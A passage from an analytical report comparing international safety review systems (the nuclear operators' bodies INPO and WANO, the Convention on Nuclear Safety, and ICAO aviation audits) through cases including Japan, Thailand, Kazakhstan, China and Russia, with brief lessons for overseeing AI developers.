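Some of the pressure comes from chief executives. INPO's board consists of the heads of utilities, and chief executives have received its plant ratings and do not want to look careless in front of one another. Utilities also have a financial incentive, because INPO's ratings have affected what they pay for insurance. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that insurers consult INPO's recommended practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

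The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator of American plants, also relies on INPO to run the accreditation of training programmes. A five-member panel decides whether to renew each accreditation, and three members must come from outside the nuclear utilities. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

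INPO also collects data between visits. Gallier reports that INPO sorts plants into four categories by how much attention they need, and that nearly 70 per cent need the least. INPO has been helping WANO to introduce a similar system, which could reveal a decline much sooner than a visit every four years, provided that plants report their figures honestly.

Most of these levers would be weaker in a state-owned industry. If the state owns a plant and would have to pay for most of the damage from an accident, a higher insurance premium may do little more than move public money around. No national regulator backs WANO, and a formal link to one would make its promise of secrecy harder to keep. Peer pressure among chief executives still works, but the head of a state company answers to ministers, who may care more about how much electricity the company produces. In Russia, one company runs all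 the nuclear plants, so its managers have no domestic rivals to be compared with, whereas China has several nuclear operators.

Some evidence suggests that INPO's approach works. A 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Camacho describes, modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. The United States has also had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979, although the tougher government regulation that followed it probably explains a good part of this.

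INPO's influence depends on companies choosing to join, and newcomers are hesitating. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers when Camacho reported on it in April 2026. Oklo hoped to join. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Deep Fission and Last Energy said membership was possible, and the other four gave no clear answer or did not reply.

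This is partly a matter of timing, since many of these firms have only designs on paper. But Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said young companies question any expense that doesn't help them make money, and have not yet seen how INPO can make a plant more reliable. Trade secrets are also an obstacle, as they would be if AI companies reviewed one another, and INPO has been signing nondisclosure agreements with developers so that they will talk to it. Established utilities have more reason to police themselves than startups without a working reactor, because an accident at any plant could make them lose reactors that are already earning money.

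The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and Nieh has justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That argument is weaker for companies that stay outside INPO.

### Evidence from Russia and East Asia

WANO has worked with Soviet-designed plants since its first review, at Paks. In 2017 its Paris and Moscow centres reviewed the Rovno plant in Ukraine, the first time two centres had shared a review. WANO does make return visits in the Moscow Centre's region. In August 2025 the centre's experts went to Armenia to check what the plant there had done since its 2022 review, according to Armenian Nuclear Power Plant's *Visit of the WANO Moscow Centre Experts to the ANPP* (2025).

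The effects of these visits are much harder to establish. Prozesky said that performance across the industry had improved steadily since WANO's founding and that members were reporting many more incidents to one another. He took the increased reporting as a sign of greater openness, which is plausible, but it could also reflect a rise in incidents. These are WANO's own claims about the whole world, so we cannot tell from them whether Russian plants improved or whether WANO was the reason.

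Wahlström and colleagues found that the same kinds of problem kept turning up in peer reviews. WANO's staff agreed and had no clear answer to it. The researchers suggested that some findings were too abstract to act on, that others reflected conflicts within an organisation that nobody knew how to resolve, and that some plants were too busy. They still believed that the reviews worked very well overall, but offered no before-and-after figures.

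In China, WANO has paid particular attention to new reactors. It set up a team in Hong Kong to review plants before they start operating, and Prozesky said most of its work was in China. INPO's staff have also been involved. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier that experts working through the Atlanta centre visit Shidao Bay, the site of an advanced Chinese reactor, several times a year and helped the plant move from construction to operation. Such regular access to a Chinese reactor site is remarkable for specialists from an American organisation, but Place did not describe any particular fault they had found or corrected.

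*Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices* (Zhou, Luo and Lee, 2026) compares how Japan, China and South Korea have adopted these practices. After Fukushima, Japanese operators set up their own institute, modeled on INPO, which reviews plants, tracks the weaknesses it finds and monitors performance between visits. In South Korea, a national system records whether operators have made corrections after an incident. China relies more on its regulator, which runs a national database of incidents and lessons. The researchers worry that Chinese plants may treat reporting to this database as a duty to the government and learn less from it.

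Zhou and colleagues also compared how much of its possible output each of a selection of reactors in the three countries was available to produce, and how much it lost to unplanned problems. These figures are public, but they are a poor substitute for WANO's findings because they leave out the seriousness of incidents, releases of radioactivity and workers' radiation doses. A plant can also have excellent figures for years while putting off maintenance it will eventually need. The researchers did not claim that WANO's practices had caused any improvement, and they noted that the secrecy of review results has made this difficult to establish.

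### The Moscow Centre after 2022

Ukraine's nuclear operator, Energoatom, began to move away from the Moscow Centre before Russia's full-scale invasion. World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022* reports that in October 2019 Energoatom, then still a member of the Moscow Centre, agreed that the Paris Centre would carry out all its reviews from 2022. The chairman of the Moscow Centre also signed the agreement.

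Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and soon seized the Chornobyl site and Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear plant. Ukraine's operators stayed in WANO but changed centres. On 31 March, WANO's board moved Energoatom and all its plants to the Paris Centre, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The Chornobyl plant, which is being dismantled and has a separate membership, followed in July. The plant said in *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022) that it could not stay with the Moscow Centre after the seizure, and that the centre had never condemned Russia's actions.

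Zaporizhzhia was a harder problem. Its Ukrainian staff kept working under Russian occupation, and in October 2022 Vladimir Putin decreed that the plant now belonged under Russian control. WANO, as an association of operators, had no means of getting it back for its Ukrainian member from Russia, which owned another member. World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia* reports that WANO's board passed a resolution to support the staff and that its London office was working out what help was feasible.

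Other companies also left the Moscow Centre. Place told Gallier that several utilities had moved to the Paris Centre because of the war, and that INPO had sent people to help it with its new plants. The Czech and Hungarian operators, whose plants had been in the Moscow Centre's region, are now on the Paris Centre's list. The Moscow Centre still operates with a smaller group. In April 2026 it held a meeting on repair documents at a Russian plant, with participants from Russia, India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus, according to Construction World's *Global Nuclear Experts Collaborate on Equipment Repair*.

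These departures matter for review quality because a centre draws many of its reviewers from its own members. The team sent to Belarus in 2025 came from Bulgaria, Iran, China and Russia. All four countries have Russian-designed reactors, so the reviewers probably knew the technology well. But Rosatom had built the Belarusian plant, and an expert from Russia's state nuclear industry may hesitate to criticise it. With fewer European operators in the Moscow Centre, its review teams are likely to include fewer people with no stake in Russia's nuclear exports.

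China may soon have a regional centre. WANO's members have approved an office in Shanghai, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that they must vote again before it becomes a full centre. Place said in January 2026 that the centre was under development and that INPO had assigned someone to it. A Shanghai centre would be closer to the world's fastest-growing group of reactors and could review them more easily. But if Chinese companies leave the Paris and Atlanta centres to join it, more of their reviewers may come from other Chinese state companies and fewer from abroad.

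## The Convention on Nuclear Safety: governments question each other's reports

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty adopted in 1994, took effect in 1996. Each government writes a report on nuclear safety in its own country, other governments send it questions, and they discuss the answers in private in Vienna. Unlike WANO's reviewers, reviewers under the Convention never visit a plant. It is the least intrusive of the nuclear industry's review systems, and almost every country with a nuclear power plant has accepted it.

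The treaty legally binds each member to have nuclear safety laws and a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Each member must also make operators chiefly responsible for safety, assess the hazards of each site and plan for emergencies. But these duties are general and set no technical limits for plants, and a member that neglects them faces no penalty. The IAEA calls the treaty an "incentive" convention in *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*. *Nuclear Safety* (2010), a study by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that the treaty had to be acceptable to countries with potentially unsafe reactors in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union.

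The convention covers only plants on land, so Russia has no duty to report on the *Akademik Lomonosov*, the floating plant that WANO reviewed in 2026.

### From national report to summary

The parties normally meet every three years. For the meeting of April 2026, national reports were due by 1 September 2025, written questions by mid-December and answers by mid-March. Each country's regulator should write its report, with help from plant operators.

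This is a lot of work for a country that takes it seriously. Staff at the French nuclear regulator, ASNR, drafted questions and comments for more than 80 countries, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), and France had to answer more than 240. In Vienna, French officials then presented their report to one of seven "country groups", each of which mixes countries with large, small and no nuclear programmes. The group praised France's plan to recruit and train nuclear workers. It also noted two difficult tasks ahead, which ASNR would already have known about: reviewing several licence applications at once, and deciding whether reactors could run for more than 60 years.

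Each group agrees by consensus on a short report about every country in it. The country under review is a member of the group, so it can presumably refuse to accept wording it dislikes.

The discussions are confidential. According to the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024), the agency publishes each national report within 90 days after the meeting unless the government objects. The public also gets a summary of the whole meeting, which contains little about any particular country. About two-thirds of the parties that answered GAO's survey opposed letting the public watch the discussions, and in 2023 the parties decided against holding group sessions by video, partly because of the risk of leaks.

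But other governments see much more than the public does. Every party can read all the national reports and the country groups' conclusions on a secure website. So a rival government can read what China or Russia has written about its own reactors and send it written questions, though it cannot go and check the answers. Nobody outside the industry can read or question a WANO review in this way.

### Iran stays outside

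The convention now has 98 parties, made up of 97 states and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). China, Russia, Belarus and the United Arab Emirates all belong. Of the countries with nuclear power plants, only Iran has not joined, and the IAEA still listed it as a non-party in February 2026. Iran does belong to the two 1986 conventions on early notification and assistance, so it has agreed to warn other countries of an accident, but it has not agreed to answer their questions about how it prevents accidents.

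Other governments tried to get Iran to join the Convention before its Russian-built plant at Bushehr began operating. Russian officials told GAO that Russia might give further help only if Iran joined. In June 2011, with the reactor close to starting, a senior IAEA official publicly urged Iran to sign, according to TimesLIVE's *UN nuclear agency urges Iran to join safety forum* (2011). Iran started the reactor without signing.

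In September 2026, Iran told the IAEA's Board of Governors that responsibility for nuclear safety rests "exclusively with each State". In the same speech, published by Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, it invited the other Persian Gulf countries to visit the Bushehr nuclear plant for a safety briefing. Iran would choose what to show, and its guests would have no agreed list of subjects to cover, so a visit might be no more open than an exchange of documents.

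### Japan's report of September 2010

The Government of Japan wrote in its *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting* (2010) that "Japan has ensured implementation of the Convention on Nuclear Safety." The Fukushima accident happened six months later. Hibbs (2015) concluded in a Carnegie Endowment analysis, *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, that Japan had apparently not been meeting the convention's standards, especially on the regulator's independence and the safe siting of plants.

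The report itself gave careful readers grounds for doubt. The Japanese regulator that prepared it belonged to an energy agency within the industry ministry, which was also in charge of using nuclear power as an energy source. Officials still described the regulator as effectively separate, because it made decisions without involving the energy agency and a commission under the Cabinet Office double-checked its licensing work.

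They were also frank about a 2007 earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a plant run by the same company as Fukushima Daiichi. At one reactor, the shaking was about two and a half times as strong as the designers had assumed. Japan had begun re-examining the earthquake safety of all its plants because of this and a new guideline, but had not finished.

At the previous meeting, in 2008, other governments came close to identifying one of the weaknesses when they asked Japan to improve its periodic safety reviews and consider back-fitting, which means upgrading old plants to meet newer requirements. Japan replied that its plants had a "sufficient safety margin" and that it therefore had no system for back-fitting. Its periodic reviews did not cover plant design. The other governments had also asked Japan to prepare for an IRRS follow-up mission, which Japan postponed.

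The accident happened before the country groups could discuss the 2010 report at their April 2011 meeting. But Japan had submitted four earlier reports, and if a government gave an unsatisfactory answer, the others could do little except ask again three years later. Japan is a democracy, and its officials may well have believed what they wrote, but officials in a closed state could have written the same sentence while knowing of a serious problem.

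### Two failed attempts at reform

Soon after Fukushima, Russia and Switzerland proposed making IAEA peer reviews and safety standards compulsory, and the agency made similar proposals. According to Hibbs, China, India and the United States refused because they saw compulsory measures as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In 2023 the convention's parties were still only "encouraged" to invite peer review missions such as OSART and IRRS regularly.

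Switzerland tried again in December 2013 with an amendment that would have set design safety targets for existing reactors as well as new ones. Few governments objected in principle to the targets for new reactors, but the United States and others with older plants said they would have to close some of them because modern safety features would be too expensive or impossible to add. Each reactor maker also wanted its government to make sure that new rules would not favour a competitor, since their designs differed. The American AP1000 is designed to hold a melted core inside the reactor vessel, while French and Russian designs catch it underneath.

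The Swiss could not win over every party at the April 2014 review meeting, so governments called a special conference for 9 February 2015. The amendment needed a two-thirds majority there, followed by ratification by three-quarters of the parties. Russia had now joined the United States in opposing it, diplomats told Reuters for *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*. Opponents argued that ratification would drag on in national parliaments, a reasonable worry given that a 2005 amendment to the treaty on protecting nuclear material had not taken effect ten years later.

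The conference never voted on the amendment. Instead, it unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which keeps the main Swiss ideas but is not legally binding. According to the German Environment Ministry's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety*, countries agreed to build new plants so that an accident would not require long-term protective measures outside the site, and to upgrade older plants to the same principles as far as possible.

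Even the Swiss seemed unsure whether their push had succeeded. In Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, Hans Wanner, the head of Switzerland's nuclear regulator, ENSI, regretted that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". In ENSI's own announcement, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, he called the result a success.

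Russia proposed compulsory reviews and two large democracies helped to block them, so resistance to intrusion did not come only from closed states. In the dispute over reactor design, a country's position probably depended more on the age of its reactors and the cost of upgrading them than on its political system. The European governments that supported the amendment had for years made their own operators upgrade old plants, so they were largely asking others to accept what they already did at home. Anyone who proposes compulsory reviews of AI developers should expect objections from the United States as well as China, especially if the rules would force a country's leading companies to change expensive plans.

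### The meetings of 2023 and 2026

The pandemic prevented the 2020 meeting, so the parties combined it with the next one in March 2023. The figures below come from the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2023) and *Summary Report* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties to the convention | 91 | 98 |
| Attended | 81 | 87 |
| Sent no national report | 8 | 13 |
| Sent a report late | 9 | 11 |
| Asked no written questions | 30 | 33 |
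| Written questions from all parties | 5,112 | 5,481 |
| Questions never answered | 72 | 79 |
| "Challenges" that groups identified for countries | 201 | 164 |

The 13 parties that sent no report in 2026 have no operating nuclear power plants. China's late report matters more because China was the only late country with operating reactors, and it has one of the world's largest fleets. Other governments had at most three and a half months to read the reports and write questions, and any delay shortened that time.

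Governments answered nearly 99 per cent of the questions at both meetings, but the parties themselves noted in 2023 that some of the answers had no technical substance. The fall in "challenges" does not show that plants became safer either. In 2026 the groups still judged countries differently, despite new checklists meant to make them more consistent, and they had less time for each country.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine dominated the arguments over both summaries, and perhaps their drafting. In 2023 every country group discussed the risks at Ukraine's nuclear plants, according to the *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2023), which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) published for 41 parties. But the summary needed the consent of every party, including Russia. The final text mentioned "the situation in Ukraine due to the armed conflict" but did not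 name Russia as the invader. The 41 parties complained that the text did not accurately reflect the discussions.

By 2026 the dispute had extended to the national reports, with Russia trying to report on the occupied Zaporizhzhia plant as its own. The UK government replied in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant, and asked the meeting to reject Russia's reporting. The parties could not agree to do that in the summary. They wrote that one country, which they did not name, had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict, and added in a footnote that some parties disagreed about the reporting. ASNR described the debate over the text as "lively yet constructive", with much of it about Ukraine.

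### A treaty that everyone can accept

Supporters of the mild approach argue that some nuclear countries would reject a binding treaty with specific requirements. The rise in membership from 66 parties in 2010 to 98 is weak evidence for this, because every country that operated a nuclear power plant had already joined by 2010 and most of the newcomers have no reactors. Major nuclear powers opposed stricter rules in 2011 and 2015, which is better evidence, although a government that votes against an amendment might stay in the treaty if it passed.

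The war has also tested the convention. Ukraine's operators left WANO's Moscow Centre, but Russia and Ukraine both attended the convention's meetings in 2023 and 2026. In 2026, Russian, South Korean and Chinese officials presented on how to strengthen regulators, and the head of ASNR met his Chinese, American and Ukrainian counterparts. A treaty with penalties might have forced the parties to decide who was responsible for Zaporizhzhia, and one side might then have walked out. Keeping both countries in the convention meant giving the public a summary with almost no information about the most dangerous situation at any nuclear plant in Europe.

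It is much harder to tell whether the convention has made reactors safer. The IAEA says that it has, but supports this mostly by describing the process, in which countries assess themselves, read one another's reports and share good practices. Hibbs thought the convention might well have raised standards, but said its success "can't really be quantified".

The most useful evidence comes from GAO, which surveyed 64 parties in 2009 and 2010 and got 32 replies, from countries with more than 92 per cent of the world's reactors. Nearly all the respondents considered the convention useful. Officials from China and Pakistan said in interviews that it had influenced their governments to make their nuclear regulators more independent and effective. That would be valuable if true, but the officials were describing their own governments, which were also under other pressures to make these changes. GAO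 could trace a smaller effect in the United States. After questions about its 2008 report, the country agreed to discuss stricter radiation limits with state governments and plant operators.

Half of the parties that replied to the survey said the lack of performance measures made the convention less useful. GAO wanted countries to include such measures in their national reports, for example by adapting the indicators that WANO already collected on unplanned shutdowns and industrial accidents. This would make it easier to see whether a country was improving, although other governments would still have to trust the figures. A quarter of the parties surveyed said they already measured their own progress, some by using the results of IAEA missions, for which foreign experts had at least visited the country.

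In 2026 the parties decided to conduct another survey of how well the convention's procedures work, focusing on recent changes to them. They will meet again in April 2029.

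## ICAO audits: published scores and warnings that cost market access

Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety can question China's report on its reactors, but they cannot check the answers or do much about a bad one. Governments have gone further in civil aviation. ICAO's auditors visit a country and ask its officials hundreds of standard questions. Anyone can look up the score, and other governments can keep out the airlines of a country that scores badly.

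### What the auditors ask

An ICAO auditor checks whether a state has a rule on brake maintenance, an inspector trained to apply it, and a record of what the inspector did when an airline broke the rule. The auditor does not test the brakes. ICAO sorts these state duties into eight "critical elements". The averages below cover 159 states and come from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

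| Critical element | What the state must have or do | Average score in 2014 (%) | Average score in 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, sites and records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that meet ICAO's standards | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. State system | Authorities with clear duties, enough staff and enough money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
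| 4. Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications and training for inspectors | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| 5. Technical guidance | Manuals, tools and safety information | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing | Checks on people and companies before they start work | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspection of licence holders | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Action, including penalties, until someone fixes the problem | 55.1 | 57.1 |

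Auditors assess these elements with "protocol questions". The 2020 edition had 790, covering eight areas that include pilot licensing, airworthiness, airports and accident investigation. If the auditors cannot get enough evidence that a state complies, they record a finding against it, so a state loses points if its officials refuse to show their inspection records. The IAEA team in Beijing was more generous. It closed several recommendations because it was confident that China would finish the work.

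The effective implementation score is the percentage of applicable questions that a state answers satisfactorily. Suppose 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to a country because it builds no aircraft. If it answers 490 of the other 700 satisfactorily, it scores 70 per cent. If it then writes 35 missing manuals and procedures, and each makes one more answer satisfactory, its score rises to 75 per cent, even with no extra inspections.

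ICAO knows about this weakness. It calls the first five elements "establishment", meaning what a state has to set up, and the last three "implementation", or how the state uses it. Governments can see a separate score for implementation, and another for the questions that matter most to flight safety.

The worldwide averages suggest that many states have improved more on paper than in practice. Between 2014 and 2024, the five establishment elements rose by an average of 9.6 points, and the three implementation elements by only 3.7. In western and central Africa, states averaged 83 per cent for legislation in 2024 but 36 per cent for resolving safety issues. ICAO also found that regulators of air traffic services often wrote guidance that mirrored the audit questions without explaining what an inspector should verify or how. Some gap is expected, since a state has to pass a law before it can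 enforce it, but ten years is a long delay.

### Follow-up and warnings

After an audit, the state draws up a corrective action plan to remove the cause of each finding. ICAO can check new laws and procedures from its headquarters in Montreal, but it normally sends a team to check whether officials apply them. Rosenkrans reports in *Leading a Quest for Transparency* (2007) that findings typically stayed open until a follow-up mission confirmed the correction, even if ICAO had accepted a detailed plan.

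The most serious finding is a significant safety concern. ICAO issues one when a state lets an airline or another licence holder keep operating below minimum standards, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. All member governments receive the technical details. If the state does not fix the problem in time, ICAO puts a red flag beside its public score.

Audits used to follow a fixed cycle of about six years. Since 2013 ICAO has used "continuous monitoring", collecting information from states online and choosing which to visit according to risk. According to its website, ICAO can also send a state a mandatory information request. If the state fails to answer properly, ICAO can issue a finding or, in a serious case, a significant safety concern.

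ICAO calls its monitoring "continuous," but it carried out only 36 full audits from 2022 to 2024. At that pace, it would need about 16 years to visit all 193 members. It had only 114 auditors on its roster, 14 of whom could audit accident investigation. States also asked to postpone ten activities during those three years. ICAO's manual now allows it to respond to an unjustified delay with an information request and eventually a warning. The IAEA could apply no such pressure when China hosted its second full nuclear review five years later than the agency had recommended.

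### From confidential advice to public scores

In 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing whether foreign governments supervised their airlines properly. ICAO started its own assessments a few years later, but only for states that volunteered, and it kept the results confidential. Accidents had been rising since the late 1980s, and governments expected heavier traffic to make this worse. ICAO made its audits universal in 1999.

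Publishing the audit results took longer. At first, other governments received a summary of each audit, and the public received nothing unless the audited state chose to release it. In 2004 ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, a technical body, rejected a proposal to name 36 states that had made little progress on fixing the problems auditors had found. Two years later the heads of the world's aviation authorities agreed to publish results, partly because they were frustrated with such states. By the end of 2006, according to Rosenkrans, 87 of 189 members had consented to publication, and it became mandatory in March 2008.

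The agreement was a compromise that let each state release either its full report or just a one-page chart rating each critical element from 1 to 10. AeroSafety World (2008) found current results online for 28 states, half of which had published the full report. Thailand had posted only the chart, and Kazakhstan and North Korea had agreed to do the same. Australia, France and the United Kingdom had also chosen the chart, while Sudan had released its full report, so closed states were not unusually secretive in this respect.

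Today anyone can compare countries' scores in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*. Foreign regulators can also read the findings that explain a bad score, which the public often cannot. This is a useful compromise between WANO's secrecy and full publication, because the governments that can exclude an airline see the most evidence.

### Canada's fall from 95 to 64

Canada's score fell from 95 out of 100 in 2005 to 64 after its 2023 audit. Niles reports in *Canada Barely Passes ICAO Audit* that the auditors wanted the government to set up systems for monitoring airlines' compliance and to make sure that air traffic controllers were properly trained and protected from fatigue. Air Canada and WestJet replied that ICAO had audited the regulator, not their operations. The transport ministry pointed out that ICAO had issued no significant safety concern.

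The airlines were right that the score measures government oversight, not how safe flights are. Canadian flights did not become a third more dangerous, and a well-run airline can stay safe for years under a weak regulator. But a regulator that is not checking properly may not notice when a worse-run airline starts to cut corners.

Harder audit questions may also explain part of the fall. In January 2022 Thailand's score dropped from 66.08 to 61.60 per cent because ICAO had changed the question list, although nothing in Thailand had changed. Comparing scores 18 years apart, or scores from two countries audited with different editions of the list, is therefore unreliable.

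The public learned the contents of Canada's confidential report because the Canadian Press, a news agency, obtained it. A journalist in China or Russia who did the same would take a much greater risk, and readers there would probably see only the score.

### Foreign governments as enforcers

ICAO cannot fine a government or ground an airline. Its findings have force because other governments control access to their own airports.

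The FAA makes its own assessments of countries against ICAO's standards and puts each country in one of two categories. Airlines from a Category 2 country cannot start new services to the United States, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under a shared code. Since 2006 the European Union has kept a list of airlines that may not fly to its member countries, and it considers ICAO's audits among other evidence. It can ban a single airline, or every airline from a country whose regulator it does not trust. Travel Tomorrow reports that in 2022 the list included 90 airlines from 15 countries with inadequate oversight, 21 airlines from Russia and six others.

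These penalties fall on companies, which gives them a reason to demand a better regulator from their government. The penalties can also be unfair, as when a careful airline loses business because its government employs too few inspectors. And they work only if the country wants something that foreigners can withhold. The same would be true of any scheme that certified AI developers on ICAO's model.

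### Thailand: reform under military rule

The Thai army seized power in May 2014. ICAO's auditors arrived the following January and found that the government had been certifying airlines without checking them properly. Asian Aviation's *CAAT* (2025) gives the country's scores over ten years, based on figures from the Thai regulator.

| Date | Event | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Audit that led to the red flag | 33.53 |
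| Autumn 2017 | ICAO removes the flag | 41.11 |
| May 2019 | ICAO accepts further corrections | 65.83 |
| January 2022 | ICAO recalculates scores with new questions | 61.60 |
| September 2025 | New full audit, preliminary result | 87.71 |

Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights in early 2015, before ICAO published its warning that June. The FAA downgraded Thailand to Category 2 in December, although the EU decided against a ban. These reactions were expensive and embarrassing for Thailand, which depends heavily on tourists.

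The military government replaced the old aviation department with a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand, in October 2015. It hired the consulting arm of Britain's regulator to help, and Thai airlines had to earn their operating certificates again. The reform changed practice as well as formal structure, because inspectors had to examine the airlines themselves.

When ICAO removed the flag, Thailand was still failing more than half of the applicable questions. The removal meant that Thailand had dealt with the immediate danger, not that its oversight was good in general. The FAA did not restore Thailand to Category 1 until April 2025, so American pressure continued for more than seven years after ICAO withdrew its warning.

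Of the countries discussed here, Thailand offers the best evidence of reform. Its regulator kept improving after ICAO removed the flag and through the return to elected government in 2019. The 2025 score was preliminary, however, and the regulator knew the questions in advance. Its director general said that ICAO gives every state the same checklist and guidance, but that auditors also check whether officials enforce the rules, including by penalising offenders, which is harder to stage than a set of manuals.

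### Kazakhstan: seven years on the European list

In July 2009, after an ICAO audit found serious problems with Kazakhstan's oversight, the EU banned all of the country's airlines except the flag carrier, Air Astana, which could keep flying to Europe under restrictions. The EU lifted the last of Air Astana's restrictions in 2015 and the ban on the other airlines in December 2016.

The exemption made sense for European passengers, since Air Astana was the country's safest airline and the one most likely to carry them. It also weakened the pressure on the government, because the company with the most to lose in Europe could keep flying there. Kazakhstan still had to satisfy foreign officials before its other airlines could fly to the EU, and it took more than seven years to do so.

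Kazakhstan's most visible reform came in 2019, when the government created a new regulator on the British model and appointed Peter Griffiths, a former head of civil aviation in Britain, to run it. That December a Bek Air jet crashed just after take-off from Almaty, killing 12 people. The government grounded the airline at once, and the new regulator withdrew its operating certificate in April 2020.

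The crash shows that a country's removal from the EU list does not guarantee that all its airlines are safe. The regulator's decision to close down a domestic airline is more encouraging, because the IAEA's reports on China's nuclear regulator lacked hard cases of this kind. The decision would have been even stronger evidence if the regulator had made it before the crash, when few people would have supported it.

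### China: ninety per cent after years of preparation

Chinese aviation was dangerous in the 1990s. According to figures China gave ICAO, quoted by Rosenkrans, the rate of fatal accidents on scheduled services fell from 1.428 per million flight hours in that decade to 0.298 in the five years before 2006. In 2001 an ICAO follow-up mission recommended 500 safety inspectors. China reported that it exceeded this number, hiring 518 over the next five years and raising its total from 448 to 966.

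ICAO's advice may have helped officials argue for the new posts, but China had other reasons to create them. Its airlines were growing fast and buying modern Western aircraft, and American regulators and manufacturers were helping to train its staff. Accidents would probably have become rarer even without an audit. Hiring inspectors still counts as real reform, because they are expensive and a government that wanted only a better report could have started with the paperwork.

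In April 2024 ICAO audited China again and gave it a score of 90.19 per cent, against a world average of 68.67. China's *USOAP-CMA Audit Experience Sharing by CAAC AGA Team* (2025) describes how officials began preparing for the airports part of the audit in October 2021, two and a half years ahead. A team of 77 people worked through 203 tasks, and from October 2023 more than 200 people from regulators, airports and support teams came together to compare Chinese practice with ICAO's standards, assemble evidence and translate answers.

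China also invited five senior ICAO auditors to conduct a rehearsal, in which they reviewed the planned answers and suggested improvements. A rehearsal helps a country learn what the standards require, but it makes the final score less informative because the auditors have already shown the country what a satisfactory answer looks like. If those auditors or their close colleagues took part in the real audit, they would also have had some interest in seeing their advice succeed.

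As part of its preparation, the aviation authority wrote or revised 40 documents on airports, including one regulation and two standards. It reports that some of them filled gaps in its rules, so airports may now be safer. But the other 37 documents were administrative, and the paper gives no example of an airport changing how it worked or an inspector penalising an airport.

China's audit scores are far higher than Canada's. China may supervise aviation better in some areas, but the gap also reflects how much effort each government put into showing auditors what it does, and China clearly put in a great deal. A high score does not commit a state to openness. China has still not published its final report on the 2022 China Eastern crash, which killed 132 people.

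An audit can also document a weakness that officials want fixed. In September 2023 ICAO auditors, in a separate programme on aviation security, criticised the Chinese committee that coordinates the handling of passengers and cargo. The aviation authority alone had issued the committee's work plan, so the plan had little influence over other ministries. According to a working paper published by ICAO, China upgraded the arrangement and held the new body's first full meeting in March 2025. Officials at the aviation authority had probably known about the problem for years, and the audit gave them an argument to use against stronger ministries.

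### Russia: a warning over planes it would not return

Before 2022, Russian airlines leased hundreds of aircraft from foreign companies, which registered most of them in Bermuda. The country of registration certifies that an aircraft is fit to fly and must supervise its condition. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western sanctions required the owners to take their planes back, and Bermuda suspended the airworthiness certificates.

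Russia kept the foreign-registered planes and on 19 March 2022 adopted a decree that let airlines add them to the Russian register without proof that they had been removed from the foreign one. The Chicago Convention, aviation's founding treaty, forbids registering a plane in two countries at once. The transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, told parliament that Russia would not return the planes: "If we did, Russia would remain without aviation."

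ICAO's response took less than three months, according to its *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022). On 28 March it sent a mandatory information request, asking how Russia made sure that aircraft had left their previous register. Russia sent no evidence of this, and its airlines continued to fly some of the planes abroad. An Aeroflot jet with a suspended certificate flew from Colombo to Moscow on 6 June. On 15 June ICAO notified all its members of a significant safety concern. Russia had 90 days to resolve the concern, which became public in September.

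Other governments had acted sooner. In April, the EU added 21 Russian airlines to its list and the FAA moved Russia to Category 2. These measures had little immediate effect, because Western countries had already closed their airspace to Russian planes. Pressure from friendlier countries probably mattered more. AVweb's *ICAO Tells Russia To Stop Registering Foreign-Owned Airliners* links a Chinese ban on aircraft with two registrations to Russia's request that Bermuda remove the planes from its register. Bermuda refused because only the owners could request it.

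Russia calls the warning political. The Russian Federation's *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025) says the country scored 80.69 per cent in its last full audit, in 2014–15, and that no auditors visited before the warning. It adds that thousands of aircraft in Russia have only one registration, yet the warning covers all of the country's airworthiness oversight. It also cites 1.6 accidents per million departures in 2020–24, compared with an average of 2.0 for ICAO's members.

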